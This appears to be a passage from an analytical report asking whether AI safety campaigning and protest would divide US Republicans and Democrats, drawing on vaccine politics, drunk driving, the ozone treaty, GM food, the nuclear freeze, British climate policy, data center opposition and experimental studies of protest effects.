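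Republicans have turned against vaccine requirements more than against the MMR vaccine itself. In the 2025 Pew survey, 78% of Republicans and 92% of Democrats thought the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. The Republican share was down from 91% in 2016. Their doubts about vaccines in general have also grown. Salon reports that in Gallup's polls, the share of Republicans who thought vaccines were more dangerous than the diseases they prevent rose from 12% in 2019 to 31% in 2024, compared with 5% of Democrats.

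Gallup's newest poll, from October 2026, suggests that the decline has stopped for the country as a whole. *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026) reports that over seven in ten Americans support childhood vaccination, but that attitudes remain less favorable than in earlier decades, particularly among Republicans. *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers* (Walker, 2026) reports that 27% of Republicans call vaccination "extremely" or "very" important, down from 52% in 2019. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 72% of all adults who gave one of those answers. It is probably the share of Republicans who chose "extremely important", which would make it a measure of enthusiasm rather than support.

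In January 2026, KFF asked 1,426 adults about individual vaccines, just after the Trump administration cut the number of diseases for which it recommends routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11.

| Vaccine | Routine for all children after the change? | Democrats confident it is safe for children | Republicans confident | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR and polio | Yes | at least 80% | at least 80% | small |
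| Hepatitis B | No | 85% | 61% | 24 |
| Flu | No | 82% | 52% | 30 |
| COVID-19 | No | 79% | 28% | 51 |

The hepatitis B vaccine, Kahan's example of how to avoid controversy, now divides the parties about as much as the HPV vaccine does. The administration may have dropped vaccines that its supporters already distrusted. In summer 2025, before it changed its advice on the flu vaccine, 55% of Republican parents had confidence in that vaccine, compared with 82% of Democratic parents. So although the parties still agree about the vaccines that the administration kept, this doesn't show that its decision caused the divide over the others.

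Agreement on the older vaccines has held up fairly well. CMM's *Poll Finds Americans Trust Vaccines* (2026) describes a February Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 92% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans called vaccines for diseases such as measles safe for children. The overall result had barely changed since 2020. In October 2026 KFF again found high confidence in many long-standing vaccines in both parties, even though Trump had recently ordered changes that included splitting the MMR vaccine into three shots. Still, YouGov's *30% of Republicans say American children get too many vaccines* (2026), from late November, found that skeptics are a large minority of Republicans.

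Trust in the CDC has fallen in both parties, at different times. Among Democrats, trust in its vaccine information fell from 88% in September 2023 to 55% in January 2026, mostly after Kennedy took charge of the health department. Republicans' trust did not recover when their party took over the agency, and stood at 43%. Republicans' trust in the government to regulate AI rose somewhat after Trump returned to office. The CDC figures suggest that a party's return to power doesn't reliably restore its supporters' trust in an institution once they see it as an opponent.

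State governments have now divided too. KFF reported in February 2026 that many states, mostly Democratic, had stopped tying their vaccine policies to the CDC's recommendations. Republican-led Idaho and Florida, meanwhile, have moved to reduce school vaccine requirements.

### Who moved first?

| | HPV, 2006–07 | California, 2014–15 | COVID-19, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What began the fight | A company's campaign for mandates | An outbreak, then a bill | A pandemic |
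| Party leaders | A Republican governor ordered the vaccine; legislators in many states refused | Democrats passed the law | Leaders of the two parties gave different messages from early on |
| Activists | Advocates and opponents of the mandates | Mainly opponents | Opponents of lockdowns, with the president's support |
| National partisan gap | 25 points in use of the vaccine by 2025 | Small on school requirements in 2019 | Visible within about a year |

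COVID-19 was the only one of the three episodes that quickly produced a large national gap between the parties, and the only one in which their national leaders took different sides almost from the start. Prominence alone can't explain the difference, because all three episodes were prominent. Mandates can't either, because states required the hepatitis B vaccine without conflict. But the pandemic was also far bigger than the other two episodes and disrupted everyone's life, so the leaders' disagreement may not explain the whole gap.

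Vaccines divided the parties without becoming an important election issue. *Vaccines and the 2024 US Presidential Election* found that very few voters considered them important in that contest. This weakens the idea that AI risk would avoid a partisan divide as long as few people rank it as their top issue.

The activists in California and during the pandemic opposed protective measures, whereas AI protesters demand them. A party that favors small government can easily adopt a movement against mandates. A movement for stricter regulation might drift toward Democrats for the same reason, but only if it asked for something Republicans dislike, and most Republicans say they want AI companies to meet safety standards. Vaccine mandates also apply to people's children, while most proposed AI rules would apply to a few companies.

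The HPV vaccine is probably the closest parallel, because the people who wanted protection did the campaigning. They made the mistakes of demanding mandatory vaccination at once and working through a group that conservatives already opposed. AI campaigners can avoid the second mistake more easily than the first. They have no equivalent of the state health boards that approved the hepatitis B vaccine, and binding rules for AI developers will mostly have to go through legislatures, in public. The quiet administrative route also had a weakness, because the federal government could withdraw its recommendation of the hepatitis B vaccine through the same kind of decision that had introduced it, without a vote in Congress.

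## Which issues became prominent without dividing the parties?

People cite climate change and vaccines as warnings because those issues divided the parties. Examples picked this way will always make prominence look dangerous. Suppose 40 issues became prominent over the past half century and 10 of them split the parties. Someone who studied only those 10 would find that every prominent issue split the parties, when only one in four did.

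We would also need to count the issues that stayed obscure. If 10 out of 40 obscure issues split the parties too, prominence made no difference. If only 2 did, prominence raised the risk from 5% to 25%, though most prominent issues still didn't split the parties. Compiling such a list would be hard, because people disagree about what counts as one issue and when it became prominent. We are also more likely to remember partisan fights, because they can stay in the news for decades, while problems the parties settle together tend to drop out of it.

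Drunk driving, the ozone layer, genetically modified food and the nuclear freeze can show whether a partisan split is inevitable, and they give some hints about what prevents one, though they are not a random sample either.

### Drunk driving

In May 1980 a driver with earlier drunk-driving convictions killed 13-year-old Cari Lightner in California. Her mother, Candy Lightner, founded the group that became Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Its members held candlelight vigils, lobbied legislators and sat in courtrooms to see how judges sentenced drunk drivers.

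Campaigners soon wanted a federal law. In 1984 Frank Lautenberg, a Democratic senator, proposed withholding highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. President Ronald Reagan, a Republican, at first objected that the federal government should not dictate to the states, then changed his mind. The Senate backed the proposal by 81 votes to 16, and Reagan signed the law that July. By 1988 every state had complied.

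Conservatives therefore had a principled reason to oppose the law, but it didn't divide the parties. The mothers didn't obviously belong to either party, and tougher treatment of drunk drivers appealed both to people who wanted less crime and to people who wanted more regulation. The campaign also had an advantage that AI campaigners lack, because hardly anyone will defend drunk driving, while opponents of AI rules can point to new medicines, economic growth and competition with China.

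### The ozone layer

The ozone case looks more like climate change. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most ultraviolet light. Nobody could see the damage, so the public had to rely on scientists. Manufacturers led by DuPont disputed the science and lobbied against regulation. The remedy was an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

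Reagan's administration negotiated the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals over the objections of some of its own officials, and the Senate approved it in March 1988 by 83 votes to 0. By then DuPont had accepted international limits and was developing substitutes to sell. A Republican president's support, cheap substitutes and an industry that stood to profit from them all made agreement more likely, but we can't tell from one case which mattered most.

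The parties' agreement later weakened. In 1995, after Republicans won Congress, a few House Republicans tried and failed to repeal or delay the CFC phase-out. In 2022 the Senate approved an amendment to the same treaty by 69 votes to 27, with all the opposing votes coming from Republicans. The amendment covered replacement chemicals that don't harm ozone but do warm the climate. Connecting the treaty to climate change may have reduced support for it, although by 2022 the parties were also further apart on almost every issue.

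### Genetically modified food

People protested against genetically modified (GM) food, and well-funded opponents fought its regulation. In 2012 Californians narrowly rejected a measure to require labels on GM food, after food and seed companies spent about $45 million opposing it, roughly five times what its supporters spent. The next year demonstrators marched in many cities against Monsanto, the largest seller of GM seeds.

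Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights* (2016) found almost no difference between the parties on genetically modified (GM) food. In a survey of 1,480 adults, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought GM food was worse for people's health than other food, and 16% of each party cared a great deal about the issue. How much people cared predicted their opinion far better than party did. Among those who cared a great deal, 75% thought GM food was worse for health, compared with 17% of those who cared little or not at all. An earlier Pew analysis also found large differences by gender and scientific knowledge.

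Distrust of GM food then grew. By October 2019, 51% of adults thought GM food was worse for health, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020). That figure is for the whole country, so it doesn't show whether the parties still agreed about GM food.

GM food is a weak test of whether prominence divides the parties, however, because it was never very prominent. Only one adult in six cared a great deal about it, and most knew very little. Neither party's national leaders made it their cause, so voters had few party cues to follow. The case does show that money and marches are not enough to create a partisan gap when party leaders stay out of the argument.

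### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s made a demand much like calls for an international halt to AI development. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982, as many as a million people rallied for disarmament in New York's Central Park. That November, nine states voted on freeze measures, and eight approved them. The eight included Montana and North Dakota, which both voted for Reagan in 1980 and 1984.

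Politicians were more divided than those results suggest. Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, led the effort in the Senate. But Reagan argued that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages, and suggested that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement. In May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, with support from 84% of the Democrats who voted and 36% of the Republicans. The Senate rejected the freeze. The Democrats' 1984 presidential nominee endorsed it, and lost 49 states to Reagan.

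In 1987 Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. Historians disagree about how much the nuclear freeze movement contributed to the treaty. Republicans' opposition to the freeze didn't stop them from supporting an arms control treaty that their own president had negotiated.

### Britain's climate consensus

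British politicians agreed on climate policy for most of two decades, through years of heavy attention and disruptive protest. In October 2008 Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, which set legally binding limits on emissions. According to the climate news site Carbon Brief, 465 members voted for it, including 131 Conservatives, and only five Conservatives voted against it.

The Labour government agreed to legislate only under heavy pressure, some of it from the Conservative leader, David Cameron. The University of Oxford's Smith School writes that Cameron saw green policies as a way to modernize the Conservatives and win back power, and that his party proposed amendments to strengthen the bill. Competition between the parties put them on the same side of a prominent issue, although it is supposed to push them apart, and garrison expects it to unite them on popular demands about AI too.

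The consensus also survived deliberately disruptive protest. In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion blocked roads and a bridge in central London for more than a week. Two months later a Conservative government under Theresa May tightened the Act's target to net zero emissions by 2050, and the House of Commons approved the change without a formal vote. Other groups blocked motorways in 2021 and threw soup at a van Gogh painting in 2022, while both main parties kept the target.

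In September 2023 the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak delayed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars by five years, but kept the 2050 net zero target. In the 2024 election the Conservatives lost power, and Reform UK, a party to their right that opposes net zero, won 14% of the vote. Kemi Badenoch became Conservative leader that November. Ward, a climate policy specialist at the London School of Economics, recounts that during 2025 Badenoch first dropped the net zero target and then promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. According to The Independent, Theresa May called this a "catastrophic mistake" that shattered a 17-year consensus, and Badenoch said keeping the law was nonsensical.

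Voters had not demanded the change. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, most still worried about climate change and wanted action, though they were also very concerned about energy bills. The protests don't explain the timing well either, because Just Stop Oil, the most disruptive group of the period, had given up street protests about six months before the repeal promise. The Conservatives' stated reasons were cheaper energy, control over energy policy and an end to campaigners' lawsuits. Resentment of the protesters may have helped Reform somewhat, but Reform's competition for right-wing votes and the cost of energy are more likely explanations for the change.

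### Data centers in red and blue states

The movement against local AI data centers is already large and has supporters in both parties. Fortune (2026), citing the research firm Data Center Watch, reports that the number of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 at the end of March 2026, with groups active in 49 states. It also reports that developers delayed or canceled at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion in those three months.

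Opposition to data centers has created some unusual alliances. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) describes conservative ranchers and farmers working with left-leaning environmental groups because both worry about water, pollution and farmland. Building unions, usually allies of the Democrats, want the data centers built. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered regulators to protect residents from higher electricity bills and promised to take away the industry's tax break. Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, imposed a one-year ban on large data centers. Legislators have proposed bans in states run by each party, but by late October only New York had adopted one, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026).

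Opponents in the two parties also give similar reasons. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found that opponents in both parties used the words "water" and "power" far more than any others. Grist, an environmental magazine, reports that 53% of conservative Republicans and 44% of moderate ones oppose data centers in their area, so conservative Republicans are closer to Democrats on this issue than moderate Republicans are.

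Public attention to data centers and opposition to them grew together. In December 2025, when most people had heard little about data centers, *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found that 36% of voters supported a local one, 32% opposed it and 32% were unsure. In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found that the share who thought data centers were bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose from 30% to 49% between January and August.

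It is harder to tell whether the parties moved apart. According to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, 47% of Republican-leaning and 24% of Democratic-leaning voters supported local data center construction in December. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), the figures for October were 24% and 4%. Support fell by about 20 points in both parties, and the gap between them narrowed from 23 points to 20. But the pollsters asked different questions, and Democratic support could not have fallen much below 4%, which could hide a growing difference.

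By July 2026, majorities of both parties opposed new data centers in their area, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. But Long and Blaeser (2026) reported that month, in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, that opposition had grown much faster among Democrats than among Republicans since January.

The size of the partisan gap also depends on the complaint. *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) found in January that Democrats were 19 points more likely than Republicans to call data centers bad for the environment, but only 11 points more likely to call them bad for energy costs. In a July poll, about two thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*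 (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reported from the same poll that most people in both parties still wanted to limit the number of new data centers. The environment has been a Democratic issue for decades, so a campaign about electricity bills probably has a better chance of keeping its Republican supporters.

Party cues were becoming clearer by the fall. Trump championed data centers, and Democrats paid for almost 80% of the 579 midterm ads in close races that mentioned them. POLITICO found that nearly half of Americans named Republicans as the party most eager to build them, up from 38% in January. Republican voters still turned against data centers, so a strong local grievance can outweigh a president's endorsement, at least for a while.

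That grievance may not extend to AI itself. In the CNBC poll, only 29% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement would back a data center within 10 miles of their home. But 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulation, and 27% preferred a pause. Campaigners against catastrophic AI risk can't assume that a rancher who opposes a data center over water will join them.

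### Comparing the cases

| | Drunk driving | Ozone treaty | GM food | Nuclear freeze | British climate policy | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent party messengers | Both parties | Both parties | Few | Mostly Democrats; Republican president opposed | Both main parties until 2025 | President favors speed; Democrats more critical; Republicans split |
| Organized, funded opposition | Limited | Strong, then the main company gave way | Strong | The president and his allies | Some | Strong, but the industry is divided |
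| Fit with views on regulation | Good in both parties | Poor for Republicans | Poor for Republicans | Poor for Republicans | Acceptable to Conservatives at first | Good for safety standards, poor for a treaty |
| Identifiable victims | Yes | Few | Few | None from a future war | Few in Britain | Some workers and neighbors; none for extinction |
| Visible activists | Bereaved mothers | Scientists, environmentalists | Consumer and food activists | Peace groups, churches | Disruptive climate groups | Several different groups |
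| Outcome | No party split | No split at first | No split as of 2016 | Politicians split, many voters did not | United for 17 years, then split | Unsettled |

Of everything in the table, the behavior of leaders in the party less inclined to regulate best matches whether the parties split. Reagan accepted the drinking age and the ozone treaty, and Cameron competed with Labour to be green. Reagan fought the freeze, and most House Republicans voted against it. The British consensus broke when Badenoch rejected it. Visible activists and funded opposition both appear in cases with and without a split.

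Five cases can't establish a general rule, especially when they were chosen by someone who knew how they ended. Leaders' choices may result from agreement as much as cause it, since Reagan had good reason not to oppose grieving mothers in an election year. Three of the four American cases also date from the 1980s, when each party in Congress still had many liberals and many conservatives. Climate change and vaccines divided voters later, when the parties were more hostile to each other, so the difference might have more to do with the decade than with the issues. GM food is the only recent American case here that didn't split the parties, and few people cared much about it.

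Judging by what party leaders have done, AI looks less likely to avoid a partisan divide than drunk driving or ozone did. Trump has taken a side, and Mills and Curi report that 21 possible Democratic candidates for president nearly quadrupled their posts about technology on X between January and mid-October. But not all other Republican leaders have followed Trump, and what campaigners ask for will affect how many do. Safety standards for a few large companies would be about as easy for a Republican to accept as limits on CFCs. An international halt would be more like the nuclear freeze, because it requires trusting a rival power to stop too. Even so, sixty House Republicans voted for the freeze, against a popular president of their own party.

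## Does protest push partisans apart?

Protest can widen the gap between the parties in several ways, only one of which involves people turning against the cause. To tell these ways apart, we need studies that report separately how Democrats and Republicans, or at least liberals and conservatives, responded. The few good ones cover climate protests, the marches after a police officer killed George Floyd, and the conservative Tea Party rallies of 2009.

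### Three ways to double a gap

Suppose 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans want stricter rules for AI, and the parties are the same size. After a protest, the gap has grown from 10 points to 20. Any of these changes could have produced it:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Both parties together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the protest | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 55% |
| Both parties move toward the cause, Democrats further | 75% | 55% | 20 points | 65% |
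| Only Democrats, the more sympathetic party, move | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 60% |
| Republicans move away from the cause | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 50% |

Only the last row describes a backlash. A campaigner who needs votes from both parties in Congress would be pleased if both moved toward the cause, even if one moved more than the other, but alarmed if Republicans moved away from it.

### Reading about a climate protest

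In *Does Climate Protest Work?*, Bugden (2020) ran a survey experiment with 1,421 people to measure the climate movement's "sentiment pool", the people who sympathize with the movement and might later support it. Some participants read about a peaceful march and others about civil disobedience, and Bugden compared their answers with a control group's.

The march increased sympathy among Democrats and independents, while civil disobedience increased it only among Democrats. Neither had any effect on Republicans. Bugden found no backlash in any group against either kind of protest, although earlier research had suggested that protest might backfire.

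Within each party, too, the effects appeared only among sympathizers, the people most certain that humans are changing the climate. Far fewer Republicans than Democrats are certain of this, so some of the difference between the parties may come from existing beliefs about the climate rather than feelings about the protesters.

The lack of a backlash is weak evidence because each group probably included few Republicans. Even if Bugden used only three groups of equal size, and a third of the participants were Republicans, each group would have had only about 160 Republicans. The margin of error for comparing two groups of that size on a yes-or-no question is about 11 points, so Bugden probably couldn't have distinguished a 5-point drop in Republican support from chance.

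### After the killing of George Floyd

A Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, on May 25, 2020. A video of the killing appeared the next day, and by May 27 protests had spread across the country.

Reny and Newman (2021), in *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence*, could measure how the George Floyd protests affected public opinion because a large survey was already under way. It reached about 870 people a day, and 364,727 in total between July 2019 and September 2020. Reny and Newman compared the trend in answers just before May 28, 2020 with the trend just after, and measured the jump between the two. Since nobody could have predicted Floyd's killing, a sudden jump on that date is unlikely to have come from something else.

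According to Reny and Newman's corrected figures, Americans' opinion of the police worsened by 0.29 points on a four-point scale. That is 28% of a standard deviation, a large change for public opinion within days. People's estimate of how much discrimination Black Americans face rose by 0.20 points on a five-point scale.

Strong Democrats and people with little racial prejudice accounted for almost all of the average change in views of the police. Conservatives and more prejudiced people either did not change their views or changed them slightly and soon changed back. The parties already disagreed about the police before the protests, and they disagreed more afterward. As in Bugden's experiment, the gap widened because sympathizers changed their views, without a measurable backlash.

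Much of the change did not last. Among strong Democrats and less prejudiced people, the shift shrank considerably over the following weeks, though several months later they still viewed the police less favorably than before Floyd's death. White Americans drifted back toward their earlier views, while more of the change persisted among Black, Latino and Asian Americans. The data end in September 2020, so they can't show whether the wider partisan gap became permanent.

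The effect of the protests is also hard to separate from the effect of the killing itself. Reny and Newman looked at 15 other police killings of unarmed Black civilians in the months before Floyd's death, none of which led to nationwide protests or much national news coverage. Opinion of the police hardly changed after any of them. This suggests the protests mattered, but the video of Floyd's death was unusually shocking and might have changed opinions by itself.

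Having protests nearby seems to have made little difference, since people in counties with no protests changed their views about as much as people in counties with several. Following the news mattered more, and views did not detectably change among people who paid no attention to politics or used no news media. The shift was larger and lasted longer among viewers of the liberal channel MSNBC than among viewers of the conservative Fox News. This fits Zaller's model, since partisan channels carry different messages about the same march.

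### A sunny day for the Tea Party

Both of those cases involve causes associated with the left. The Tea Party was a conservative movement against taxes, government spending and the new Obama administration's policies. On April 15, 2009, the deadline for filing federal taxes, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies in more than 500 places.

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain to estimate how rallies in April 2009 affected voting in November 2010. Comparing counties with large and small rallies would be misleading, because conservative counties would have had larger rallies and more Republican votes anyway. Rain keeps protesters at home, but a wet day in April 2009 has no obvious influence on how people vote in November 2010. The study therefore compared counties where it rained with counties where it didn't, after allowing for each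 county's usual chance of rain, population and past elections. Rain cut attendance roughly in half.

The places that stayed dry differed from the rainy ones in several ways a year and a half later:

| Outcome in 2010 | Average | Difference in dry places |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for Republican House candidates, as a share of the population | 15.0% | 1.0 point higher |
| Votes for Democratic House candidates, as a share of the population | 12.8% | 0.1 points higher, which could easily be chance |
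| People who strongly support the Tea Party | 12.0% | 5.7 points higher |
| People who oppose higher taxes on incomes above $250,000 | 22.8% | 5.8 points higher |
| People with an unfavorable view of Obama | 24.5% | 4.6 points higher |

The larger rallies brought out more Republican voters but apparently didn't win over many Democratic voters or provoke more of them to vote. Here again, protest seems to have moved people who were already sympathetic. But Madestam and colleagues did not break down the survey answers by party, so the people who changed their opinions could have been Republicans, independents or even some Democrats.

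Members of Congress also responded. In 2010, representatives from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote than those from rainy districts, out of 24 votes scored by the American Conservative Union, an advocacy group. Democratic representatives in dry districts were also 9 percentage points more likely to retire, but only about a dozen Democrats in the whole sample retired, so that figure could depend on a few people's decisions.

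The difference was, if anything, larger in 2010 than in 2009. If the protests had influenced politicians only by showing them what voters already thought, it should have faded as polls and elections gave them better information. Madestam and colleagues think people who met at the rallies went on to organize local groups and persuade their neighbors. Dry counties had about 13% more Tea Party organizers for their size than rainy ones.

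The evidence on votes is weaker than the evidence on the movement's growth. Madestam and colleagues tested their results by repeating the analysis with the weather on 627 other April days, when there were no such rallies. About 9% of those days showed an "effect" on Republican votes at least as large as the real one. For all outcomes combined, the figure was only 2.9%, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

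Comparing counties also can't reveal a national backlash. If television coverage of the rallies made Democrats across the country angrier at the Tea Party, it would have done so in dry and rainy counties alike, and the comparison would not detect the change. The study measures the effect of a larger local crowd, not the movement's overall effect on relations between the parties.

### Do disruptive tactics divide people by party?

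Campaigners often assume that blocking a road will anger conservatives more than liberals. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on how people react to such tactics. The paper calls a protest extreme if people see it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both.

The experiments covered causes from both sides, including animal rights, Black Lives Matter, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Participants learned about activists who used either more moderate or more extreme tactics. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Willer works, in one scenario anti-abortion activists blocked the entrance to a clinic. In another, opponents of Trump caused a traffic jam to stop carloads of his supporters from reaching a campaign event.

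Feinberg and colleagues found that people supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics. In all six experiments, people became less likely to identify with the protesters, that is, to see them as people like themselves. In five, they also became less supportive of the movement's central cause. Statistical analysis of three of the experiments suggested that people first judged the behavior immoral, then felt less emotional connection to the protesters, and then identified with them less. Dolan (2020), in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*, quotes Feinberg as saying that extreme anti-Trump protest made people more willing to support Trump.

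These effects depended little on people's ideology or earlier views on the issue. Conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who blocked a road. This kind of backlash doesn't necessarily widen the gap between the parties.

Stanford Graduate School of Business adds that extreme protest is unlikely to change people's opinion of a cause with a long history of moral debate, such as abortion. Most people have not spent decades debating AI risk, so extreme protest may more easily damage their opinion of that cause.

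These results and Bugden's finding that civil disobedience increased sympathy among Democrats could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Bugden compared each protest with a control group, while Feinberg and colleagues mainly compared extreme protest with milder protest. If support for a cause were 50% without any protest, 58% after a march and 54% after a blockade, the blockade would raise support by 4 points compared with no protest but lower it by 4 points compared with the march.

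When pollsters ask people directly about disruptive protest, the answers suggest a wide partisan split. In a survey summarized by Climate Advocacy Lab, 69% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats said that disruptive but nonviolent climate protest decreased their support for action on climate change. Even among Democrats, slightly fewer (21%) said that it increased their support.

The 69% doesn't show a backlash of that size. Many Republicans had little support for climate action to lose, and saying that a protest "decreased my support" is also an easy way to express dislike of the protesters. Bugden's experiment, which didn't rely on people to explain their own opinions, found no drop in support among Republicans, though its sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

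### Newer research on disruptive protest

More recent experiments have made the effect on support for the cause look less certain. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes research in which extreme protests reduced support for the activist group but made people more concerned about climate change than moderate protests did. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, an experiment with a large American sample, people supported activists less if they broke the law than if they marched legally, but the type of protest did not affect support for the activists' goal of ending new oil and gas drilling.

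People can therefore dislike protesters and still agree with them. That would reassure AI campaigners if it were equally true in both parties, but these results combine all participants. Among 1,000 people, a rise in concern among Democrats could hide a smaller fall among Republicans.

Research on Just Stop Oil in Britain has the same problem. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites polling from before and after the group's protests, but the fund pays for disruptive climate activism, so it has an interest in finding that such activism works. The Daily Climate's *Climate protests may shape politics more than you think* reports that controversial protests can increase support for more moderate climate groups, which researchers call the radical flank effect. Neither gives evidence on whether Conservative and Labour voters responded differently.

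Surveys taken before and after a protest can also mislead because people may give the answers they think are expected of them. A critic quoted in *Protest movements*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such surveys of the British public are very vulnerable to this. A comparison group doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who have just heard about a protest may feel more pressure to give the expected answer than people who haven't.

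Reviews of the research reach mixed conclusions, partly because researchers use different methods. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, a study of German news coverage, lists studies in which disruption reduced support for activists or their policies, others in which it did not, and others in which it increased concern. It notes that the contrasting results often come from different kinds of study.

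### What about protest over AI?

No published experiment appears to have compared how Republicans and Democrats respond to seeing a protest about AI. In the closest study, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue in rich democracies. They conclude that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people.

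If that is right, making AI more political could reduce support for campaigners without dividing the parties at all. But Battiston and colleagues did not study protest, and a march may affect people differently from a political message in a survey.

We can still make a rough prediction from the existing evidence. In the climate and policing studies, protest mostly moved people who already sympathized with the cause, and most of them belonged to one party. Sympathy for AI rules is spread more evenly between the parties. 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, while 82% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans believe that global warming has begun.

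Suppose a protest inspires one in ten sympathizers in each party to call their member of Congress. For AI, about 8% of all Democrats and 6% of all Republicans would call, a difference of 2 points. For climate change, the figures would be about 8% and 3%, a difference of 5 points. Protest would then divide partisans less over AI than over climate change, because more Republicans are sympathetic on AI.

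This prediction depends on Republicans and Democrats who want AI rules reacting to protesters in the same way. Those Republicans might react differently if they see the protesters as political opponents. Bugden's experiment can't settle this, because it was about an issue that had already divided the parties.

### How large would an experiment have to be?

An experiment testing whether AI protest affects Democrats and Republicans differently would need far more people than most such studies recruit. Researchers can use the whole sample to estimate a protest's overall effect on opinion. To compare the parties, they have to estimate the effect separately for Democrats and Republicans, with half the sample each, and subtract one from the other. Each estimate is less precise than the overall one, and subtracting them combines their errors.

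As a result, the margin of error for the difference between the parties is twice as large as for the overall effect, so detecting a partisan difference takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. If the partisan difference is half as large as the overall effect, detecting it takes 16 times as many.

The table below shows the smallest effects that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting. The calculations assume two parties of equal size, no independents, and a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split. Only half the participants see a protest.

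| People in the experiment | Smallest overall effect | Smallest difference between the parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 points | 18 points |
| 3,000 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 12,500 | 2.5 points | 5 points |

Suppose an AI march raised support for regulation by 6 points among Democrats and 1 point among Republicans. Most campaigners would want to know that, but an experiment with 1,000 people would very likely miss the difference.

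Sample size also matters for the finding that reactions to extreme protest hardly depend on ideology. Feinberg and colleagues had 3,399 participants across six experiments, or about 570 in each. An experiment of that size, split equally between liberals and conservatives, could reliably detect a difference between them only if it was nearly half a standard deviation or more. The entire shift in Americans' opinion of the police after Floyd's death was smaller than that. Consistent results across six experiments make a very large ideological difference unlikely, but the experiments could have missed a moderate one.

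Small samples can also make a protest appear to affect the parties differently. Suppose a protest raises support by 10 points among Democrats and 4 points among Republicans, each with a margin of error of 9 points. A researcher might report an effect among Democrats and none among Republicans. But the difference between the two effects is 6 points, with a margin of error of about 13, so the protest may have affected both parties equally. The summary of Bugden's results also lists effects in some groups and none in others, so it is weaker evidence of a partisan difference than it first appears.

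Reny and Newman had enough interviews to avoid this problem, but they interviewed different people each week, so they can't be sure how much of the change came from individuals changing their minds. Some people could instead have moved between groups, for example if they stopped calling themselves Republicans. Reny and Newman found little sign that the protests changed which party people identified with, so this is a minor concern.

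### The reactions that an experiment leaves out

Experiments also give everyone in the protest groups the same exposure, but in real life a blockade may reach millions of people who would never hear about a march. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, makes this criticism of the research on extreme tactics. If a march wins over 4% of the people who hear about it but reaches only 5% of the country, it wins over 0.2% of the population. A blockade that wins over 1% of those who hear about it but reaches 40% of the country wins over 0.4%. Wide coverage helps only if the average reaction is favorable, and it would also magnify any difference between Democrats' and Republicans' reactions.

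Experiments also leave out how politicians respond to a protest, which is a more serious omission if voters mostly follow their party's leaders. Participants read about a protest for a few minutes and then answer questions, before any politician or cable channel has reacted to it. Even a perfect experiment with 100,000 people would measure only the direct effect of seeing the protest. If that effect widened the partisan gap by 1 point, and leaders' reactions would have widened it by another 10, the experiment would miss 10 of the 11 points.

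Researchers could add politicians' reactions to such an experiment. Some participants might read that Trump had condemned an AI march, others that a Republican senator had spoken at it, and others only about the march. This would show how much each reaction mattered, but not which one a real march would provoke. Politicians decide how to react partly based on the size of the crowd, its demands and who turned up.

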